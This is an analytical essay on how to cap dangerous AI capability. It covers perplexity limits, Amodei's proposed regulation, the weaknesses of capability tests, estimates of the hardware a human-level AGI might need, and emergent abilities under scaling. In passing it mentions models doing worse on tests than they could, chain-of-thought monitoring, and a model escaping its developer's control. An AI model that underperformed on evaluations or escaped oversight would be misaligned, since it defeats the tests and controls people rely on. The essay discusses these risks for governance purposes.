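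Pachocki published some of OpenAI's loss values, measured on the company's internal code. They are low because code is more predictable than most writing. The table gives perplexities calculated from these losses, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
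| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI gave open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

He chose this measure because he thinks most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, the main run in which it learns to predict text. Later steps such as prompting and reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities the model already has. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has also stayed useful for longer than other tests. The tests that researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's tests would have revealed little about GPT-2, but researchers can measure the perplexity of all these models.

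A limit on perplexity also stays equally strict as training methods improve, whereas a compute cap loosens. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same perplexity with a tenth of the computation, the compute cap becomes ten times looser. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute for this reason. A developer can also track perplexity throughout training and stop when the model reaches the limit.

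Pachocki worries most about AI improving its own training. OpenAI's model began to produce important mathematical results quite suddenly, and he thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He doesn't expect work on monitoring to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before they cross it. One example of such a requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AIs read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers.

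### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies because they train on different data and test on different text. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's values, because they don't have its code.

Loss per token and perplexity also depend on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total error of 200 nats. One divides the page into 250 tokens, so its loss is 0.8 per token and its perplexity is 2.2. The other divides it into 200 longer tokens, so its loss is 1.0 and its perplexity is 2.7. This difference comes only from tokenization, yet it is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's figures. Companies could correct for it by dividing the total error by the number of characters, but they would also have to agree on a shared text that none of them had trained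 on.

Another weakness is that perplexity only covers pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much better at mathematics and programming. A company at the limit could therefore stop pretraining and use its chips for reinforcement learning, which would make its models more capable, perhaps dangerously so, without changing their perplexity.

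Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so the loss has a floor above zero. A model that goes from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if the floor is 0.3. Pachocki expects that near the floor, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to large gains in intelligence, so a limit set slightly too loose could let through a much more capable model.

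Most importantly for where to set a limit, nobody can tell from a perplexity value what a model can do. Pachocki admits that it was not at all clear in advance that the abilities in the table would appear at those values. Someone who knew in 2023 that a future model would reach 0.76 could not have worked out that it would do original mathematics. He extrapolated from recent progress to get his range of 0.68 to 0.70, where he thinks more surprises are likely, but he says he doesn't know what they will be. D might be in that range, or well below or above it.

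Perplexity is also an odd choice for limiting how far AI may exceed people, since no point on the scale corresponds to human ability. A loss of 0.76 is better than 0.91, but neither number shows whether a model understands computer security better than the people guarding a network. OpenAI would presumably need its other tests to measure that.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on the same day as Altman and Brockman published theirs. They want common standards for the industry, while Amodei wants Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, testing, auditing, and independent evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and pace the development of the most advanced models.

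The last of these comes closest to a cap on capability. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says the authorities could block a company from training or using a model if its abilities exceeded certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The company could go past those limits once its safeguards were good enough. This is similar to Anthropic's own 2023 policy, except that the government could enforce it.

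The speed limit would instead require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. This would give researchers more time for safety tests and security work, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Enforcing the wait doesn't require knowing D. But the wait helps only if the tests find the danger in that time and somebody acts on the result. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of just 14 days, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

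Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead and that companies can build AI safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wants to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it. Casar's position is stricter than Amodei's, but a regulator would still have to decide which systems are too powerful. If it did so by testing them, the ban would depend on the same measurements as Amodei's limits.

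In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but does not know how to write a requirement that a company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He also thinks companies have not given the embedded evaluators quite the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A compute cap has an advantage here, because an inspector who counts chips and hours relies much less on the company's goodwill.

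### Whether tests can find the dangerous level

Any limit on capability needs tests that show when a model is approaching D. Testing is most advanced for software, where METR estimates a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours of work. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far below the limit by the lowest value and at more than five times the limit by the highest.

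METR did not consider these figures robust. It has too few long tasks to measure such capable models, and regards any result above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Making longer tasks is slow and expensive because people have to be timed doing them. To time a single 270-hour task, METR would need to pay an expert for almost seven weeks. It would need many such tasks, probably with several experts for each, and developers would release more models while it was making them.

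The measurements can still show large differences between models. METR can say with some confidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is far beyond GPT-4, whose time horizon was a few minutes. But tests become less precise as models get close to solving their hardest tasks, and a limit near D would need the most precision for the most capable models. Even if we knew a model's time horizon exactly, we wouldn't know how many hours of software work a catastrophe requires. A model may also do worse on a test than it could.

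When test results are unclear, a developer can treat the model as having crossed the threshold, a rule Anthropic adopted in 2024. Anthropic did this in May 2025, applying its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons.

OpenAI faced a more serious case in 2026. The highest level in its safety framework is Critical, which for cybersecurity means, roughly, that a model can break into many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later, it began a limited release with restrictions on the model's hacking abilities.

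In one respect, this supports limits on capability. OpenAI recognised the danger before it released Astra, and could restrict the hacking while letting customers use the model for other work. But OpenAI had already trained Astra by then, and it took more than three weeks after finding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level to assign that level. If Critical had been the level at which a model could escape its developer's control, the tests would have come too late.

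Acting on "cannot rule out" also works less well as models improve. If tests can no longer show that any new model is below the threshold, every new model gets the same designation, which then doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. In practice, the limit becomes the capability level at which the tests stop working, which may be far below D.

Biology researchers have gone beyond written tests, and their work shows how hard it is to measure capability better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted tasks resembling those needed to make a virus from genetic material. The models already did well on written biology tests, so the trial tested whether they would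 also help novices with laboratory work.

Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people against five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely.

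These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, and they suggest that scores on written tests can exaggerate how much a model helps in practice. But they are only weak evidence that AI gave no help. A standard calculation shows that, because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The trial could easily have missed a doubling, which would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

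The researchers would have needed more than 600 participants to have the same chance of detecting a doubling. Newer models also come out before such trials finish, so a government that wants to use this kind of evidence to set a limit has to either guess how much better the next models will be or make developers wait for the next trial.

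## How little hardware a dangerous system might need

A government can make a developer wait for the next trial only if it knows that the developer exists. Developers are fairly easy to find while training a leading model takes thousands of chips. If a dangerous system could run on a home computer, a cap on large clusters might only delay it until somebody worked out how to write the program. Governments would then have to watch everyone's computers or stop relying on hardware limits.

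Most estimates of how much hardware a dangerous system would need start from the human brain, because the computation it performs must be enough for general intelligence, given the right software. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to working out whether you have enough bricks for a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

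The brain therefore helps show how much hardware would be enough to match a person. The dangerous level D could be lower, if a system can be dangerous while less capable than a person, or higher, if one human-level mind isn't much of a threat.

### Counting the brain's operations

Joseph Carlsmith did this research for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. His full study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), relies most on counting the signals between neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The estimate multiplies three quantities:

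FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. A single addition may be enough to represent what a spike does at a synapse, since it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount. He allows up to 100 operations in case the biology is more complicated. The two ends of the range are

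10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires. With about 10^11 neurons, the total again falls in the same range. He thinks learning plausibly fits within that range too. The brain has other kinds of signal, but most are slower, rarer or less precise, so he doubts that they add much.

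Carlsmith's firing rates are much lower than those in many older estimates, which often used about 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use a lot of energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses. For his ranking of computers, Cogliati assumed 200 calculations a second at each of 100 trillion connections. With Carlsmith's firing rates and one operation per spike, the same connections would need 200 to 2,000 times fewer calculations.

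Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. At the speed Meta got from its H100 chips, reaching the first figure would take two or three chips, and reaching the second would take 2.5 million.

Carlsmith warns that the science is far from settled, and his other methods give widely varying estimates. One starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scales up to the whole brain. If the retina only detects edges and motion, the estimate for the brain is 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. If replacing the retina takes as much computation as the neural networks that best predict its signals, the estimate is 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Many published estimates are closer together, but most of them multiply the same few quantities, and Carlsmith notes that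 if that approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

A computer also needs enough memory, besides being able to perform enough operations. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every synapse, so his program had to rebuild the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### Byrnes's gaming computer

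Steve Byrnes argues that much less hardware could be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he considers an AGI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after the method for building one becomes widely known. He thinks there is a 75% chance that it could run at human speed on one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card already sold in shops.

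Byrnes uses Carlsmith's formula but picks the low end for two of the three quantities. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better estimate than 10^15, partly because the higher number comes from assuming that every neuron has as many synapses as the large ones in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also allows one operation per spike instead of up to 100. The result is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and an RTX 4090 does about 8.3 × 10^13.

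He expects the real requirement to be lower still, because an AGI wouldn't have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers with vastly less work than it would need to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a PC a thousand times faster. Less exact imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

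Byrnes suggests that this could reduce the requirement by a factor of 100, but admits that he gives no justification for the number. His estimate of 10^14 doesn't depend on the reduction, so the reduction serves as a safety margin. If each spike takes 100 operations, the two factors cancel out. The console example only partly supports his argument. Even the rough imitations needed a processor about eight times as fast as the original, so moving a program to hardware it wasn't designed for can also require more computing power.

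His argument about memory is more surprising. He originally estimated that an adult has learned at most about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so that is at most about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's estimate of 125 terabytes is more than ten thousand times larger.

To get his figure, Byrnes compares people with GPT-3. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it knows about 100 times as much as any person about things like grammar, celebrities and insects. A person's share of that kind of knowledge would then take about one gigabyte. He thinks at least a tenth of the cortex stores it, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he imagines someone permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years:

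100 × 7.9 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^10 bits, or 10 gigabytes

If anything, he thinks 100 bits a second is too high.

Byrnes suggests that a brain might use a thousand synapses to store one bit because synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The brain's visual system probably also learns to detect edges separately for each patch of the visual field, while a computer program can learn it once and reuse it everywhere.

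The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could go through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough, because people do not search everything they know at every moment. Someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles a drawing from their schooldays until a friend reminds them, which would not happen if the brain checked all its memories several times a second.

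In June 2024 Byrnes corrected two parts of this argument. A reader had pointed him to Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Even as compressed text those books might take 3 gigabytes, and Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress. Byrnes now feels more comfortable with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. He had also confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a great many possible explanations, nearly all wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them.

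Byrnes kept his 75% unchanged, saying he had already left plenty of room for error. That seems too relaxed. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the PC would have to keep most of the 100 gigabytes in ordinary memory, which the card reads much more slowly. This could still work if people use only a little of their knowledge at a time. But Byrnes believes that a real AGI must keep learning while it runs, so it would need the extra capacity too. He guesses that this capacity matters for less than 1% of the brain's activity, but that figure is hard to check.

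### Reasons to expect a larger machine

When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that a human-level AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated. That is 3,000 times his figure. He suspects that they assumed AI would reach human level through greater scale, without important new ideas. If so, they were predicting how AI would develop, while he was estimating how little computation good methods could eventually need. The higher estimate is more striking because the Metaculus question requires less ability than von Neumann had.

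He found only one forecaster, Anthony Aguirre, who gave a specific argument for such high numbers. Aguirre later proposed the cap of 10^27 FLOP. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit, and Aguirre would be surprised if evolution had not brought the brain within a couple of orders of magnitude of it. If it did, the brain's energy use implies far more computation than a count of spikes suggests. Byrnes replies that the brain spends much of its energy moving signals around, which doesn't require erasing anything. If he is right, the brain's energy use gives an upper bound on its computation but is a poor estimate of it.

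A commenter on Byrnes's post objected on more practical grounds that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse, with most neurons not connected to each other. A program imitating the brain on a card would fill the grids mostly with zeros and waste most of its operations, so the commenter estimates that it would need about 10^17 FLOP/s. The program would also have to fetch about one byte from memory for each useful operation, which at 10^14 operations a second would take 100 RTX 4090s.

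Byrnes answers that a program doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring. If the brain used so many synapses in order to save computation, he argues, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He estimates that the parts of the cortex that do similar work to GPT-3 use 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds it takes to have a thought, ten times the 3 × 10^11 he gives for GPT-3 to process a token and learn from it. But by the rule of six, GPT-3 needs about 10^12 FLOP for this, so the cortex uses only about three times as much. Nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a thought, so the comparison suggests at most that the brain is not enormously more efficient than a language model at handling language.

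| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s at the speed Meta got |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10^14 | 0.25 |
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 2.5 |
| Copying the brain's sparse wiring on graphics cards | 10^17 | 250 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 750 |
| Carlsmith: less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 2.5 million |

MIRI's agreement would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If either of the first two estimates is right, anyone with 16 H100s could run a human-level AGI, provided the chips had enough memory. If either of the next two is right, running one would take an illegal cluster, but intelligence services might not find a cluster that small. So the 3,000-fold disagreement between Byrnes and the forecasters matters less for enforcement than its size suggests. A cap on large clusters could reliably stop people from running an AGI only if the AGI needed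 much more compute than the Metaculus median.

### Guesses far below the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made much lower guesses. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably write a program that runs on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and thinks as well and as fast as a person. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got an AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thought this might take a hundred or a thousand years.

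Byrnes knows of no written justification for either guess, and he doubts the one about the 286. The chip can address at most 16 megabytes of memory, about a six-hundredth of his original estimate for a person. He suspects that the world is too complicated to handle with so little stored knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work things out from scratch each time. Someone else pointed out that a 286 is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of a live video.

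Yudkowsky also rejects the brain as a guide. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he compared estimating AI's computation from the brain's to matching "an unknown key to an unknown lock". People know in detail how bodies and computers use energy, and can see that the amounts are almost unrelated. He expects that someone who understood general intelligence would find that the amounts of computation used by brains and AI are almost unrelated too.

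This is a good reason to distrust any exact number based on the brain, but it doesn't support any particular lower number. Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build an AGI but thought explaining them would be harmful if they were right, so nobody else can check whether an AGI built on them could run on anything close to a 1995 computer. Cogliati goes further and is fairly certain that an accidental AGI was possible by 2010, and perhaps by 1985, but his reason is again survivorship bias.

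In 2018 remarks that Byrnes quotes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at both. He based this on chess, which seems to demand a great deal of human intelligence. A program can beat any person at chess with a network much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible, because he thinks superhuman chess takes fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. The comparison is less direct for science because the human brain is better suited to science than to chess, and nobody knows how much better.

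If he is right, D could be far below the level of a human brain. Yudkowsky is sceptical. When Ngo raised a similar possibility, Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine a mind with a chimpanzee's general intelligence making progress in new areas of science just because somebody had specialised it for research. But he allowed that a superintelligence could build such a mind on purpose.

The disagreement is about whether science is one narrow skill, like chess, or needs the ability to deal with almost anything. Chess has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself and see who won. A scientist often has to work out what the rules are, and an experiment may take months. So science as a whole probably won't compress into as small a program as chess does, although parts of it might. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes better than people do but is useless for most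 other work.

### What small models can already do

Small neural networks offer evidence that doesn't depend on the brain. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people so they could count exactly how many bits of factual information the models had to learn. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared often enough in training, even when each parameter took up only 8 bits of memory.

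At that rate, a network would need 50 billion parameters to hold the 100 billion bits that Byrnes first attributed to a person. At 8 bits each, those parameters would take up 50 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 4090. It is therefore less plausible that an AGI could run on his gaming PC if it has to store knowledge the way today's models do. It might instead store facts more compactly than a language model, or look them up on a disk.

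The same result weakens Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit of "10 Gb", which they chose partly to keep an AGI from having permanent access to Wikipedia. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. At 8 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 7 gigabytes, so it fits if "Gb" means gigabytes. If "Gb" means gigabits, the limit allows only about 1.25 billion parameters, which could hold about 2.5 billion bits of fact, so most of Wikipedia would not fit.

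Using facts is a different ability from knowing them, and small models have quickly become better at it. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) compared open models by how many parameters they needed to reach a given level on standard tests. The best ability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.1 needs the memory of about sixteen RTX 4090s. At that rate of improvement, a model with the same scores would fit on a single card after four doublings, or about 14 months.

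That is a projection, and it may fail before then. Models appear to store at most about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a small model cannot store all the facts a large one can, however well it reasons. Developers can also train a small model to do well on test-style questions, and it may then do worse than we would expect from its scores on long or unfamiliar work, which a takeover would presumably require.

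Tiny networks can do well at narrow tasks. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, described the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that improves its answer by repeatedly passing it through the same few layers. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which requires inferring a rule from a few coloured grids, and outscored several large language models of the time with more than ten thousand times as many parameters. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 14 megabytes, so it would fit in the memory of a 286, though it would run very slowly.

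However, it cannot hold a conversation or write a program, and it needs separate training for each kind of puzzle. So it supports Christiano's point about chess but provides little evidence about general intelligence. A cap designed to exclude AGI might still be too loose if a narrow system could do serious damage, for example by helping someone design a more dangerous virus. Such a system would need people to supply the plan and do the laboratory work, which makes it more like a weapon than an escaping AGI.

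### Running a system and training one

Most of these estimates are for running a finished system. Training one usually takes far more computation, because it involves running the system again and again. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A cap on training could therefore keep people from creating a system that a home computer could easily run.

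Brains are very different in this respect. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to become a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. At his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, the whole upbringing comes to

10^14 × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

which is about a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Even at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is below MIRI's limit of 10^24. Developers would need permission for such a run, but they would have to ask for it. Sixteen H100s running at the speed Meta got could do 6 × 10^22 FLOP in less than four months without attracting any attention.

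Byrnes made a bolder prediction in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent, but he expects somebody to discover a different method, closer to how the brain learns, that could train a human-level AGI from scratch on something like one gaming card. It would use a thousandth of the computation that went into training language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the new method would need about 2.5 × 10^21. One RTX 4090 could do that in a year, and MIRI's agreement wouldn't require permission for it.

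Byrnes's main evidence is that the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and that the instructions for building a brain fit into a rather small genome. This suggests that the learning method is fairly simple, even though nobody has found it. The main objection is that evolution shaped the brain over a very large number of lifetimes before any baby starts learning, and AI developers may have to replace that work with computation of their own. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. But he acknowledges that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and that simulations based on them have no practical use. It therefore seems premature to be confident about how little hardware a computer would need to do what the cortex does.

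He also thinks it may not matter much whether training takes little computation. If only a few large companies could train an AGI, somebody would sooner or later leak or steal the finished model, and others could modify it with far less computation. This is a strong objection to licensing a few developers, but a weaker one to a worldwide ban, because a model that nobody has trained can't be leaked or stolen. The amount of computation needed for training is therefore the more important number for MIRI's agreement, but the brain is a less reliable guide to it.

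Byrnes doubts that people with large clusters would use more capable AGIs to defend against small ones, though some people think this defence would keep small AGIs from mattering much. Governments already have more than enough power to ban experiments that make germs more dangerous, but have not done so. He also thinks that releasing a new pandemic takes a certain level of ability, however capable others are, and that one or a few AGIs as good at science as von Neumann could probably do it. A cap on large clusters would make defence even harder, because it would limit the defenders' machines but not gaming PCs.

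*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that, if Byrnes is right about training, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build a superintelligence once the method was known. Inspecting large data centres would then be only slightly useful. The remaining option would be to stop researchers from finding or publishing the method, which Byrnes considers too unlikely to be worth discussing. MIRI's agreement does try to restrict such research, and in his view those restrictions would matter far more than the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

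## Whether capability rises gradually or suddenly with scale

If Byrnes is wrong and a dangerous system does need a large cluster, developers can approach the dangerous level D in stages and test each model. The tests give useful warning only if the next model resembles the last. Anthropic chose its sixfold buffer, for example, on the assumption that a model would show weak signs of a dangerous ability well before it had the ability. If an ability can go from absent to strong within one fourfold increase in compute, a developer could test every model carefully and still be unprepared for the next one.

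### How loss falls with compute

The best reason to expect gradual change is that loss falls smoothly as developers spend more compute. It follows a curve called a power law:

loss = E + A / C^b

C is the training compute, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate by training many models. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives this form from a more general law in which too few parameters and too little data each add error.

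Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.7, b is 0.15, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 2.0. That is 0.3 above the floor. Quadrupling the compute multiplies this gap by 4^(−0.15), or about 0.81, so the new loss is

1.7 + 0.3 × 0.81 ≈ 1.94

Quadrupling it again brings the loss to about 1.90. Each increase removes about a fifth of the remaining gap, and the curve never drops suddenly.

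Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale. They also concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than training data. GPT-3, released the same year, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to details such as how each team counted parameters and tuned training settings, which matter most in small models.

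Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning matters, using models of 4 million to 268 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 256 combinations, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of models about eight times as large. But when they extended the curve much further, separate fits to similar data disagreed widely, because small models give a poor estimate of the floor on loss. A fourfold increase in compute is well within the range where these predictions worked, so a developer who has tuned the smaller models well can probably predict the next model's loss.

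### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The next model's abilities are harder to predict than its loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide a large change in one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.1, but this lowers the overall loss by only 0.0003, which is too small a change to show on the loss curve that the model has learned arithmetic.

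Jason Wei and colleagues collected many apparent jumps in capability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. When they plotted test scores against training compute, scores on many tests stayed near the level of guessing for several orders of magnitude and then rose steeply. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models alone could not predict such abilities.

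One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it saw one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and used about eight times as much compute, later beat chance. The next smaller PaLM model used about as much compute as GPT-3, so the results don't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually between those two levels. Finding out would require training models at intermediate sizes.

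In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the tests. They gave arithmetic problems to models from the GPT-3 family and scored the same answers in two ways. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but performance improved smoothly when they counted how many digits were wrong. By asking many more questions, they also found that the smaller models could sometimes do the sums, but too rarely for a short test to detect.

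Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed to find there appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

Exact matching can create a jump because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. The table gives the results for a 50-step task.

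| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 95% | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 61% | practically 100% |

When accuracy per step rises only from 95% to 99%, the model goes from usually failing the task to usually completing it. Steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge about the digits of a sum. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the figures in the table.

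How sudden the jump looks to a developer depends on how quickly the errors disappear. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right and completes the task 8% of the time. If a fourfold increase in compute removes a fifth of its errors, about the same proportion as in the loss example, the next model will complete the task 13% of the time. Removing half of the errors would raise that to 28%, and removing four fifths would raise it to 61%. So before choosing how much to scale up, a developer should measure how fast the error rate on individual steps has been falling. This is possible even while every model still fails the whole task, but only if the developer knows which steps a dangerous task consists of and can test each one.

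### When only the whole task counts

A smoother score makes the jump easier to foresee, but the jump is still real. Somebody who wants to shut down a power grid may gain nothing from an AI that gets 45 of the 50 steps right, unless they can do the other five themselves. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that, in a test where models unscramble words, the number of errors in an answer is a poor guide to whether the whole answer is right, which is probably what people want to know. If harm requires completing the whole task, the sudden curve is the one that matters for D.

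This problem is worse because an attacker may need only one success. As the last column of the table shows, a model that gets 90% of steps right has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A developer who ran the same 100 attempts as a test would have a 60% chance of seeing only failures, and might conclude that the model could not do the task. Real attackers may not get 100 attempts, because early failures can alert the defenders. But when failure carries little risk, such as when someone looks for a flaw in software on their own computer, a model could be dangerous well before it succeeds reliably.

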